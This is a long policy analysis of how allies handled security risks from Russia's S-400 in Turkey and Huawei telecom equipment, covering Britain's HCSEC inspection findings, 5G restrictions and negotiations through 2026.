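In spring 2019 Turkey disputed the technical objection to the S-400 and proposed a joint technical group, with NATO taking part, to examine whether the system endangered the F-35 and what safeguards might help. The United States did not take up the proposal before removing Turkey from the F-35 programme. American officials thought the answer was already clear, and they probably suspected that Turkey was stalling until the missiles arrived. Not taking it up was still a mistake. A study could have measured the risk from the radar, tested how well segregation would work and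 made it harder for Turkey to call the decision political. If American officials were right, it would have done little harm beyond taking some weeks and revealing a few secrets about what the United States could measure.

Turkey later offered to limit how it used its S-400s. In February 2021 its defence minister, Hulusi Akar, suggested that Turkey could treat them the way Greece treats the Russian S-300s it keeps on Crete. Greece, another NATO member, has since ordered F-35s. Bulgaria also had S-300s, as did Slovakia until it gave them to Ukraine in 2022. So NATO can tolerate Russian air defences in its members' hands.

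The comparison only partly supports Turkey's case. Bulgaria and Slovakia inherited their systems from the Soviet period. Cyprus bought the Greek missiles in the 1990s, and they went to Crete to defuse a crisis with Turkey. The S-300 is an older design, and its presence on Crete has even been useful to air forces that might face it, since Israeli pilots reportedly practised against it. CAATSA also covers only deals made after it became law in August 2017. But the age of a contract doesn't affect what a radar can record. Once Greek F-35s are flying near Crete, Greek crews will be able to match radar echoes to flights, as Turkish crews could have done, and the United States will rely on Greece to keep Russians away from the recordings. It trusts Greece to do that but not Turkey, which may well be reasonable, but is a judgement about governments that engineering can't settle.

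Turkey seems to have kept the S-400s inactive anyway, as had been proposed. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the batteries were in storage, according to Today.Az's *Kremlin* (2026). Turkey had spent $2.5 billion on them, and leaving them unused suggests that by then it valued them mainly as something to trade. Its officials still objected to the sanctions on principle, calling them "incompatible with the spirit of alliance" two days after Trump promised to lift them, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye expects US to lift all sanctions, defense officials say* reported.

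### India bought the same system

In October 2018, more than a year after CAATSA became law, India signed a contract worth over $5 billion for five S-400 regiments. The first equipment arrived in late 2021. A month before the signing, the United States had used the law to sanction a Chinese military procurement agency for buying S-400s and Russian fighters. But neither the Trump nor the Biden administration sanctioned India, issued a formal waiver, or decided that the purchase had triggered the law. In 2022 the House of Representatives voted to urge a waiver, but the provision did not become law.

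Some of the difference makes technical sense. India had no F-35s on order and no NATO data links, so its S-400 radars put much less American technology at risk, and there was no aircraft programme to expel it from. It had also bought most of its arms from Moscow for decades and could not switch quickly. But none of this bears on CAATSA, which targets money going to Russia's arms industry, and India paid Russia about twice as much as Turkey did. American governments of both parties wanted India as a counterweight to China and were unwilling to lose it over one contract. Turkey had few supporters left in Congress by 2020, after its offensive against America's Kurdish partners in Syria and a series of other disputes.

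Trump weakened the technical case further in February 2025, when he said he was paving the way to provide India with F-35s. India had by then put several S-400 regiments into service, and it used them against Pakistan that May. The offer did not quickly lead to a sale, and American officials might have attached conditions to one. But a president willing to consider selling the jet to a country with working S-400s can hardly tell Turkey that the combination is impossible. Even Brody, who opposes any sale to Turkey, names India as a suitable final destination for the Turkish batteries.

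### The negotiations of 2026

As late as December 2025, Turkey's defence ministry said there had been no new developments on the S-400. The same week, the American ambassador, Tom Barrack, said American law barred Turkey from returning to the F-35 programme while it operated or possessed the system.

On 3 June 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the law obliged the administration to keep the sanctions and that it could not readmit Turkey under the circumstances, according to *18 Members of Congress speak out against Turkey's reinstatement* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Trump contradicted him on 7 July. "We're going to be taking the sanctions off," he told reporters in Ankara before meeting Erdoğan at the NATO summit, and he said he would consider selling the F-35 (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly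 sell F-35 fighter jets*). Vice President JD Vance had already disclosed that the Pentagon was studying how to sell Turkey the jet even though Turkey still had the Russian system.

Before lifting CAATSA sanctions, a president must send Congress a report justifying the step and wait 30 days, or 60 if he sends it during the summer. Congress can pass a resolution to stop him, but he can veto it, so opponents in practice need two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 the House voted 362 to 53 against lifting sanctions on companies belonging to the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska, but the resolution fell three votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate.

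Lifting the sanctions would not release the aircraft either, because Section 1245 would still apply. On 22 July the State Department wrote to Congress that Turkey "has not yet met these conditions", according to The Jerusalem Post's *State Dept. letter, Turkey does not meet legal requirements to receive F-35*. By mid-August the sale had stalled, and Semafor's *'At a standstill': Türkiye's F-35 buy faces headwinds* (2026) mentioned disabling the S-400 as one possible solution. In October a Turkish reporter asked Trump why the sanctions were still in place. Trump replied that Erdoğan was a friend and gave no timetable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump sees no obstacle to lifting Türkiye sanctions*.

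Turkey had meanwhile begun looking for a country to take the missiles. Its foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, raised a transfer to a third country with President Putin in June, according to the Bloomberg report. Russia's consent matters because its arms contracts restrict what buyers may do with the weapons. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 26 September that Moscow could agree if the new owner was friendly to Russia and took responsibility for servicing the system, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Kremlin*. That leaves few countries that both Washington and Moscow might accept. Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* mentions a media report of a possible resale to the United Arab Emirates, whose own F-35 purchase stalled partly over its Huawei network. A reporter at the White House suggested Azerbaijan.

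The Turkish defence minister, Yaşar Güler, met the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, at the Pentagon on 30 November. Turkish media quoted Güler as saying that Ankara was ready to give up the S-400s and that the two sides needed to settle the matter before the Democrats take control of Congress in early 2027. The next day Trump told reporters that Turkey had "agreed to get rid of the 400" and would get the F-35s. *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses* (Holland and Pamuk, 2026) reports a more cautious statement from Hegseth, who said that Turkey was looking for a place to move the missiles and that he and Rubio would have to confirm the move before Trump could choose to sell the jet.

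The Turkish response on 3 December confirmed much less than Trump had claimed. Defence ministry officials said contacts on the sanctions, the F-35 and the F-16 purchase "will continue", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense officials*. Ministry sources called the Pentagon meeting extremely positive but did not repeat the claim that Turkey had agreed to give up the missiles. Neither government has announced a signed agreement, named a recipient or reported that any battery has left the country, and the sanctions remain in force. Trump talks of selling aircraft, while Güler asked for Turkey to return to the programme and receive the 100 jets it first planned, on the original terms, although other companies took over the Turkish production work long ago.

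The administration also has little time. If it sends Congress its report on the sanctions after the first days of December, the 30-day review will continue into the new Congress, where the opponents will have more votes.

### Whether exclusion worked

If the aim was to keep the F-35 away from a Russian radar in Turkish hands, excluding Turkey from the program fully achieved it. Turkey has never had an F-35 on its own soil, so its S-400 crews have had no Turkish F-35 flights to compare with their radar returns. The United States did this in July 2019 by keeping the aircraft, before Congress passed the lasting ban in Section 1245.

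By December 2026, excluding Turkey from the F-35 program had produced only statements and had not made it give up the S-400. Turkey accepted the loss of the jets, the money and the factory work and kept the missiles for seven years, even after Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States informally suggested in 2022 that Turkey send them to Kyiv. It also arranged to buy Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain, and 24 more from Qatar and Oman to fill the gap, and it is developing its own fighter, the Kaan. Turkey still depends partly on the United States, because current versions of the Kaan use American engines. The Trump administration reportedly notified Congress in June 2026 of a possible sale of about 80 of these engines.

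Defenders of the policy can reply that the pressure took time to work and led to Güler's offer. They have a point, since Turkey is offering the missiles in exchange for exactly what it lost. But other things also changed in 2025 and 2026. Trump returned to office and was eager to please Erdoğan, Turkey's relations with Israel, which flies the F-35, got much worse, and the coming change in Congress set a deadline. Exclusion gave Turkey a reason to bargain, and these changes probably explain the timing. The effect on other buyers is just as hard to isolate. Turkey never bought the second batch of S-400s that Erdoğan talked about, whereas India went ahead with its purchase and was not penalized.

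The rule against possessing the S-400 had a clearer effect. In early July Trump said he had "no concerns" about Turkey, and officials were looking for a way to sell it the jet while the S-400 stayed in the country. People close to the talks had suggested boxing up the system or moving it to Incirlik, a Turkish air base that American forces use. By December Trump was saying that the United States couldn't sell the jet if Turkey had the S-400. Congress had chosen a test that a friendly administration could not easily get around. Brody defends this test by arguing that a government can unpack a system it has boxed up, and that a rule against use would have needed constant monitoring.

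But the rule goes further than the radar problem requires. A stored radar records nothing, and Turkey could not have switched it on in secret for long, because a working radar gives off signals that American satellites and aircraft are good at detecting. If the rule had covered only use, the United States might have rewarded Turkey for storing the batteries, and could have withdrawn the reward as soon as it detected a signal. Since the actual rule gave no reward for storage, for years Turkey had no reason to offer anything short of full removal, which it wasn't prepared to do.

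The rule also gave Russia a say in the outcome. Turkey can switch its missiles off whenever it likes, but it can't lawfully transfer them without Moscow's consent. Russia can refuse, delay or ask for something in exchange, and the United States can't certify that Turkey has met the law until Russia decides. Returning the missiles to Russia would end Turkish possession, but Brody argues that this would defeat the purpose, since Russia could use them against Ukraine or hand them back once the F-35s had arrived.

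## Britain's inspection of Huawei equipment, 2010 to 2020

Turkey asked for a joint technical study of its Russian missile system in 2019 and never got one. By then Britain had spent more than eight years studying equipment from Huawei. The Chinese company had won a contract in the mid-2000s to help BT, the former state telephone company, upgrade its network, and it later sold to Vodafone, EE, O2 and other large British operators. The government allowed these sales and in 2010 agreed on safeguards with Huawei. The most important was a laboratory where vetted engineers would look for weaknesses in the company's products.

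### A laboratory that Huawei paid for

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and fully funded the centre and employed its staff, but the centre's first duty was to meet GCHQ's requirements. Staff generally needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. Andy Hopkins, who ran the centre until 2015, had spent 40 years at GCHQ, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*.

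Huawei paid the centre's inspectors, which invited suspicion. In 2013 a parliamentary committee asked for an urgent review of the centre and a bigger role for GCHQ in overseeing it. The review concluded that the centre was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers, but recommended an oversight board, which began work in 2014. GCHQ's head of cyber security, Ciaran Martin, chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as his deputy. The other members came from government departments, Huawei, the centre, BT and Vodafone. The board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ had the final word.

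The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and it reported no major concerns. For 2019 it found that three reports had gone to Huawei before the government or the operators saw them, though all three concerned low-impact flaws. The auditors did not judge the quality of the testing or whether this was a sensible way to supervise a supplier, because the board had left both questions out of their remit.

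The clearance rule kept the centre small. Between April and December 2015, the centre received 359 applications and made 12 job offers, according to the board's *Annual Report 2016*. It had about 30 staff at that time and 39 at the end of 2019.

### From source code to the running network

The engineers tested most products individually. They checked how well each product handled bad input, ran automated checks on its code, and compared its settings with the security baseline Huawei had declared. They aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. A few times a year, they rebuilt part of an operator's network in the laboratory, with the operator's real settings where possible, and attacked it as an intruder might. This took much longer, but it showed which flaws would matter in practice.

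Much of the work was on source code, the text that programmers write. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. Engineers can read source code fairly easily and binaries only with great effort. But what they learn from source code applies to a network only if the supplier built the installed binaries from the source code they read.

Engineers can check that the source code they inspect matches the software Huawei ships by using a reproducible build, which the board called binary equivalence. Huawei hands over the source code and its compilation tools. The engineers compile the code themselves and compare the result with the version Huawei ships to customers. Small differences, such as the build date, are harmless if the engineers can explain them. The operator then has to install that same version.

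The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and seems to have supplied it since 2017, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*. The board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything. Still, the engineers inspected an incomplete copy for about six years, although complete access to the code was a main argument for the arrangement.

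Even with the full code, the centre's builds did not match the software Huawei shipped. Huawei used outdated compilers, some of which could produce different output from the same input, and its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work. By early 2018, one of the four products in a trial had a repeatable build, but no operator could install that version because it depended on other software that British networks didn't have. The centre had verified eight builds by the end of 2019. The board still described the work as a special project for Britain, when repeatable builds should have been a normal result of how Huawei made software.

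### The findings from 2014 to 2018

The centre completed five tests of individual products in 2014, ten in 2015, 27 in 2017 and 39 in 2018. In its first three reports the board was satisfied that the risks to national security were under control, and it repeated that conclusion in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). That conclusion now looks too generous, because in 2015 the engineers had found three flaws serious enough to require action in live networks, and GCHQ thought Huawei's code was improving but still below good industry practice. No one could yet confirm that the code the engineers inspected was the code running on equipment in use.

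The board's *Annual Report 2018* lowered its verdict, offering "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks. One reason was the failure to reproduce builds. Another was that many circuit boards in British networks relied on another company's software, including an old operating system, that would lose normal support in 2020, before Huawei planned to retire the products. The operating system kept all its programs in one shared area of memory, so a flaw in any of them could expose the rest.

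The *Annual Report 2019* contained the most detailed evidence. The engineers compared two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base station, the equipment at a mast that connects phones to the network. They looked at how it used OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many products rely on. A well-run product has one up-to-date copy, so that a single fix is enough when someone finds a flaw. The older version had 70 full copies of four releases and 304 partial copies of 14 releases. The newer version was a real improvement, with only six full copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

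The engineers also counted how often the software on one public-facing board used unsafe functions to copy and format data. These functions don't check whether data will fit in the memory set aside for it, so an attacker can send too much and overwrite adjacent memory, sometimes taking control of the machine. Huawei's own rules prohibited unsafe functions, but they made up about 1,200 of some 9,600 calls, or roughly one in eight. Among calls to functions that copy text, the share was 22 per cent.

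In some places programmers had also given an unsafe function a name that included the word "safe", so someone reading the source code would see what looked like a safe call while the equipment ran an unsafe one. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

The board asked Huawei for a plan to repair this one product. Huawei's answer mostly described its existing procedures, and it made no real progress in four more weeks. Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board had not seen what the money would pay for, and similar promises since 2012 had changed little. The board again gave only limited assurance, and could give that much only because the engineers knew the defects in the installed equipment well. It did not think British networks had become more vulnerable than the year before.

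### After 2018

In 2019 the centre tested 42 products and found significantly more flaws than in 2018. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that now supervised the work, attributed the increase to better inspection and a few badly written components. The worst flaws were in equipment for fixed broadband lines, and operators had to take extraordinary measures to protect their networks. Huawei fixed the flaws, but its fix added a command that could switch off some of the product's other defences.

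The next year, Huawei fixed everything the centre reported, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021*. By the end of 2020, only a quarter of the circuit boards with the old operating system still needed attention. But the board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software, and the pandemic had cut the number of product tests to 24.

### Bad engineering or a hostile state

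In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The evidence supports that conclusion. Dozens of outdated copies of a public software library look like the work of hurried programmers. An intelligence agency would want fewer flaws, and ones that other agencies could not find in public databases.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed in Huawei's response (2019) that the 2019 report confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors, meaning hidden ways in that someone has left on purpose. But the NCSC had given an opinion only on the defects it had found, and that opinion doesn't rule out that somebody planted one of the several hundred flaws. A missing length check is just as useful to an intruder whether the programmer forgot it or left it out under orders, and a deliberate flaw of this kind is easy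 to deny.

Huawei had a stronger argument about fairness. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* records that in 2020 the company called for every supplier to face an equally demanding test. Britain had no comparable public record for Huawei's main competitors, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. The NCSC's reports showed that Huawei fell short of good practice, but not how it compared with them. That comparison matters a great deal if the worry is criminals exploiting sloppy code, but less if it is what Beijing could order a Chinese company to do.

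### The British plan for 5G

In January 2020 the British government set out how operators could use high-risk vendors, suppliers that a government restricts because of their ownership, home state or security record. The rules kept these vendors out of a network's most sensitive functions and away from sites such as nuclear plants and military bases. The vendors could supply up to 35 per cent of the rest of a 5G network, a cap that TechRadar's *UK security experts criticise Huawei practices again* also reported. Operators that used them also had to follow safeguards designed by the NCSC, which in Huawei's case included the work at Banbury.

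The plan relied on a distinction between two parts of a mobile network. The core consists of the central systems that identify subscribers, direct traffic and manage the network. The access network, often called the edge, consists of the masts and base stations that phones connect to. If Huawei supplied only part of the edge, it could not see or control the whole network from there, and most base stations would keep working if its equipment failed.

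The cap also ensured that operators used more than one supplier. British officials worried about depending on too few companies as well as on Huawei, and banning Huawei would have left Ericsson and Nokia as the only large alternatives. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson software, with no hostile state involved, cut off mobile data for about 30 million people on O2's network for most of a day.

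### Australia's objection

Australia had rejected this approach in August 2018, when its government told operators that using suppliers likely to be under a foreign government's orders could breach their security duties. Its technical argument was that 5G weakens the distinction between a network's core and its edge. Older networks kept their sensitive functions in a few central buildings. In 5G, many of these functions are software that can run on ordinary servers, and operators can reduce delay by moving some of them close to the masts. Mike Burgess, who then led the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to GCHQ, said in a speech that October that a threat anywhere in a 5G network would threaten all of it.

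Britain defined the core by function. The NCSC's advice listed the functions that a high-risk vendor such as Huawei could not supply, and the ban applied wherever an operator put them, even on a server beside a mast. In 2018 the oversight board had already expected that the NCSC would have to reassess its methods for 5G and other designs that move computing to the edge.

Britain was right that 5G networks still have a boundary between the core and the edge. The international 5G standards define the core functions separately from the base station and specify how the two communicate, so an operator can tell them apart and put filters between them. How much damage an attacker at the edge can do depends on how well the operator has built its network. The NCSC noted that most British operators limited which equipment an outsider could reach, and it knew of no one who had exploited the 2019 flaws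 in Britain. The boundary gets harder to police as core functions spread from a few buildings to many sites, but operators can still police it with more money and care.

Australia was right that guarding the core is not enough. A base station decrypts a phone's radio traffic before passing it on, so whoever controls the station can read anything the phone's apps have not encrypted themselves. Someone who can switch off thousands of base stations at once can do enormous harm without touching the core. In 2015 the Banbury centre ranked the mobile access network as the top risk, taking into account how much of it a single vendor had supplied. The 35 per cent cap limited that share, but losing a third of the country's base stations in a crisis would still be a disaster for the people who depended on them.

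Australian officials had also considered a harder case. Simeon Gilding, who had worked on the problem at the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote in January 2020 that his team had imagined itself as an attacker who could give secret orders to a 5G supplier. The team then drafted long lists of safeguards against such an attacker but could not find a set that would work.

The published record does not show how much risk the British plan would have left. Britain released a detailed report every year, while Australia published short statements and speeches but no test results. Britain's reports still helped Australia's case, because Britain's safeguards assumed a supplier with good engineering practice, and from 2018 onwards the board repeatedly found that Huawei did not meet that standard. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station,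 and the centre had to examine each separately.

### The limits of inspection

The inspections were worthwhile. Operators learned about hundreds of flaws that criminals and other states, as well as China, might have used. Huawei fixed many of them under pressure that a single customer could hardly have applied. When the engineers found a flaw of national importance, they could delay telling Huawei until Britain had protected itself, as they did in 2019.

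A search that finds no backdoor is weak evidence that there is none. A few dozen people could read only a small part of Huawei's code and had to rely on automated tools for the rest. A reproducible build, which lets inspectors check that the binary matches the source code, would not have ruled out a backdoor either. The NCSC pointed out that such a match does not show that the code is secure. A match also does not show that the compiler is safe. In 1984 the American computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. An inspector who used the supplier's compiler would reproduce the backdoor, and the two binaries would match. Tests of Chinese AI models have a similar problem, because nobody can read a model's weights as an engineer reads source code.

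Each inspection also covers only one version of a product. Huawei regularly sent out patches that changed a large part of a product, and the repair that added a way to switch off defences showed that a new version can quickly undo an earlier result. Refusing updates leaves known flaws open, so the operator has to keep trusting the supplier for as long as the equipment is in service. A clean inspection this year can't stop the Chinese government from demanding something of Huawei next year.

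American sanctions did more to undermine the arrangement than any of the centre's findings. When the United States restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, the restrictions also applied to the centre, which had trouble getting some of its testing tools. Huawei moved it into a separate company in November 2020 to get around this. The larger problem was that Huawei began replacing American components, so the centre's engineers would have to examine unfamiliar hardware as well as software. The United States tightened its rules again in May 2020, and the NCSC doubted that it could still give enough assurance about some products. That July the British government abandoned the cap and ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

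## Allied decisions on Huawei, 2018 to 2026

The United States began pressing its allies to exclude Huawei in 2018. The allies had much the same public evidence but reached very different decisions. Australia excluded Huawei before Australian operators had built 5G. Britain ordered the company's removal from 5G in July 2020, partway through the rollout, reversing a decision made less than six months earlier. Germany took years to agree on partial limits, and Spain still uses Huawei equipment.

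### Australia moves early

Australia's August 2018 ban on Huawei 5G equipment cost little because operators had almost none to remove and could keep their Huawei 4G equipment. The company hurt most was TPG, an internet provider that had planned a new national mobile network around Huawei equipment. It abandoned the project in January 2019 and blamed the ban.

The cost to Australia of China's response is harder to estimate. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances that included the Huawei decision, while China was restricting imports of Australian barley, wine and coal. Most of those restrictions followed Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, so the Huawei ban probably explains only a small part of them. Australia has kept the ban under governments of both main parties.

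### Why Britain changed its mind

In January 2020 the head of the NCSC thought the 35 per cent cap and other safeguards made the risk from Huawei manageable, though The Diplomat's *5G and Huawei* (2020) noted that the safeguards might limit how well the network performed.

The assessment changed because the United States restricted Huawei's supply of chips. In May 2019 it had put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with American technology. Huawei could still design its own chips and pay TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to foreign factories that used certain American machines or software to make chips to Huawei's designs. Almost every advanced factory used them.

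The NCSC then had to judge products that did not exist yet. Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around chips from other makers, using unfamiliar design tools, and British engineers already had trouble vouching for the current equipment. On 14 July the minister responsible for telecoms, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that operators must stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove it from their networks by the end of 2027.

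Ministers were also under political pressure to act. In March, 38 Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled to demand an end date for Huawei, and China's new security law for Hong Kong hardened opinion further. Some details of the order fit the official explanation. For example, it left Huawei's 2G, 3G and 4G equipment in place because the American chip rule affected only future products. But it also made operators remove 5G base stations that Huawei had built with its old chips, which the rule doesn't obviously explain. Most likely, the rule gave ministers a sound technical reason to do what their own party was about to demand anyway, and made them do it sooner.

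The UK Parliament gave the government legal powers over high-risk vendors in 2021. In 2022, ministers used them to make the removal order legally binding on 35 telecoms companies. The 2027 deadline still stands.

### Germany bargains with its operators

Germany had more to lose from a ban, because it is Europe's largest telecoms market, its operators had bought heavily from Huawei, and its carmakers earned much of their profit in China. Many Germans also distrusted American warnings about spying, since they had learned in 2013 that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Merkel's phone. In October 2019 Germany declined to ban Huawei and said it would put all suppliers through technical evaluation. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, called this the biggest setback to the American campaign. That December the Chinese ambassador, Wu Ken, warned publicly that excluding Huawei would have consequences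 and mentioned German cars in the same remarks.

Germany's interior ministry later wanted strict limits, including on antennas, but the digital ministry resisted. By the time the coalition agreed in July 2024, the first deadline had slipped by a year (Bloomberg, 2024). Operators must remove Huawei and ZTE, the other large Chinese supplier, from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029, they must also replace the two companies' "critical management systems" in the rest of the network (BMI, 2024). The operators signed agreements that make these deadlines legally binding, according to heise's *5G Security Network*.

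The agreement let Huawei's base stations stay. Rühlig (2025), in a paper for the French institute Ifri, judged the agreement largely symbolic. That is a little harsh, because management software can send one instruction to thousands of base stations, and taking it away from Huawei closes a real route for sabotage. But Huawei still writes the software inside each station and supplies its updates. The deadline for the core also required little change, because the operators had already mostly chosen other suppliers for their 5G cores.

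Germany may now go much further. According to dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), which relays reports in Handelsblatt and Golem, the network regulator plans to class every function of a 5G base station as critical. The interior ministry could then ban particular suppliers. The regulator argues that base stations carry out central security and control functions and that a failure could spread beyond one region. Australia made a similar argument in 2018. Every German operator calls the plan disproportionate, Deutsche Telekom warns that service would suffer, and Huawei objects to a blanket classification. The regulator has set no date.

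### From a European toolbox to a European law

In January 2020 the European Union published a "toolbox" of recommended measures for 5G. ECIPE, a trade-policy institute in Brussels, explains that member states agreed on a common way to assess suppliers, but each national authority still decided whether a risk existed in its own country. This led to many new laws but much less removal of equipment. Cullen International's *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (2026) surveyed the 27 EU members plus Britain, Norway and Switzerland in March 2026. Only Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary and Switzerland had no framework, and Croatia had proposed one.

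A framework for restricting suppliers may only give a minister a power that is never used. In October 2024, Cullen International's *Update on 5G security measures across Europe* (2024) named only four EU countries that had explicitly banned a Chinese supplier: Germany, Estonia, Romania and Sweden. Hartmann, a journalist reporting on new data about the equipment, found that 17 EU countries still lacked comprehensive plans to reduce their dependence on Huawei and ZTE. Chinese equipment fell from 100 per cent of Belgium's 5G networks at the end of 2019 to 41 per cent five years later, but in Romania it fell only from 61 to 44 per cent, despite the ban.

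In January 2026 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act to replace persuasion with binding rules. Under the proposal, the Commission could designate whole countries as sources of digital risk, treat suppliers with ties to them as high-risk, and exclude those suppliers from essential infrastructure. Operators would have 36 months to remove the equipment. *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) presents this as the natural next step after the toolbox.

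The European Parliament has since sought to tighten the proposal, while member states have sought to loosen it. Parliament's text cut the removal period to two years, while Spain had asked for four, according to El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026). Other governments wanted a deadline that would vary with the risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives (Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026), citing Politico, reports that at the end of November the governments dropped the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Their version keeps the power to ban or remove equipment from individual companies.

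Designating a country would place the burden on its suppliers as a group. Without a designation, officials have to make a case against each company, and companies can fight each case in court. An Estonian operator, Elisa, has already challenged its government's decision to label Huawei high-risk, and the Estonian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. But a company-by-company test addresses China's main complaint, that Western governments judge its firms by nationality and not by evidence. The Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels welcomed the move away from designating countries. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that failing to name adversaries would weaken the EU. Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a final text.

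### The threat to withhold intelligence

American officials began to link Huawei to intelligence sharing in 2019. That March Richard Grenell, the ambassador in Berlin, wrote to Germany's economy minister that the United States could not maintain the same level of cooperation if Huawei helped to build Germany's 5G network. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, warned that in the worst cases intelligence sharing and military ties would be ruled out (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, *The US Way or Huawei?*, 2023). President Trump repeated the threat in 2020, according to ECPS (2024), a Brussels centre that studies populism.

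Germany went ahead with Huawei, and Britain did the same in January 2020. Neither lost its intelligence relationship with the United States. Two days after the British decision, Pompeo said in London that the Five Eyes partnership would endure. The United States may have withheld particular reports without announcing it, since agencies rarely publicise such things, but no ally has publicly complained of a cut in intelligence sharing over its 5G suppliers.

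The US threat to share less intelligence with allies that used Huawei equipment was hard to carry out. Classified reports travel on separately approved channels, so a Huawei mast in Berlin doesn't expose them. The United States also needs the intelligence that Germany and Britain collect, and it has large bases in both countries. In May 2019 Trump made the security warning sound like a bargaining position when he said that a trade deal with China might cover Huawei.

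Congress adopted a narrower, enforceable measure in the defence act for 2021, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the risk from a host country's 5G suppliers before it bases major weapons or sizeable new units there. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, assumed that some allies would use Huawei whatever Washington said, and advised the government to plan for Chinese disruption of their networks.

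### Spain and the wiretaps

The threat returned in July 2025 over equipment much more closely tied to intelligence work than phone masts are. The Spanish press reported that the interior ministry had awarded Huawei contracts worth €12.3 million for equipment to store recordings from court-ordered wiretaps. The recordings belong to Sitel, a system that the police and other security services use.

Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, the chairmen of the Senate and House intelligence committees, asked the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, to review what the United States shared with Spain. They feared that China could learn what Spanish investigators knew. Even without the recordings, a list of tapped numbers would show Beijing which of its agents were under suspicion. The Spanish government replied that the system met national security standards and posed no risk.

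Storage equipment that only holds files, on a network with no outside connection, has no obvious way to send them to China. The danger comes from maintenance, as it did with Turkey's S-400s. If Spanish staff maintain the equipment themselves, destroy failed disks and encrypt the files with keys that never pass through it, the risk is small. The government did not publish enough detail for outsiders to check whether these precautions are in place.

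Chinese intelligence wants this kind of material. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several of the largest American telephone companies and reached their systems for court-ordered wiretaps. The companies had kept Huawei out of their networks for years. The breaches give Spain a good reason to protect Sitel, but they also show that replacing Huawei as a supplier would not be enough.

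At the end of August 2025, Spain cancelled a separate contract, worth about €10 million, for Telefónica to install Huawei equipment in a network for universities and research centres. The government cited its digital strategy and strategic autonomy. Spain kept the wiretap storage, and neither country announced any reduction in intelligence sharing.

The issue has since entered Spanish party politics. Barro (2026), in *El PP auditará si China accedió a escuchas policiales sobre corrupción*, reports that the main opposition party plans to audit whether China gained access to police wiretaps in corruption cases, and that the units handling the recordings expect to drop Huawei if the government changes. The current government, by contrast, has kept Huawei in the country's mobile networks (El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026)) and asked the EU to protect existing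 public contracts with the company from any ban (El Español's *El Gobierno de Sánchez exige a la UE un blindaje para contratos* (2026)).

Spanish operators can't base their plans on a policy that may change at the next election. Orange Spain now wants Huawei to promise to refund whatever Orange invests in Huawei equipment if Spain or the EU bans the equipment, according to Telecompaper's *Orange Spain seeking Huawei reimbursement if Chinese equipment banned*.

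### What removal costs

In July 2020, Dowden told Parliament that the British government estimated the January limits on Huawei had already added up to £1 billion to the cost of 5G and delayed its rollout by a year. It expected the full ban to bring the totals to as much as £2 billion and two to three years. BT alone had estimated that complying with the January limits would cost £500 million. The government did not compensate operators, but it gave them seven years to remove Huawei's equipment, so they could retire much of it at about the time they would have replaced it anyway.

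The UK government required operators to remove Huawei from their core networks by January 2023, then extended the deadline to the end of that year. BT missed the new deadline too, with some of its older mobile services still running through Huawei equipment.

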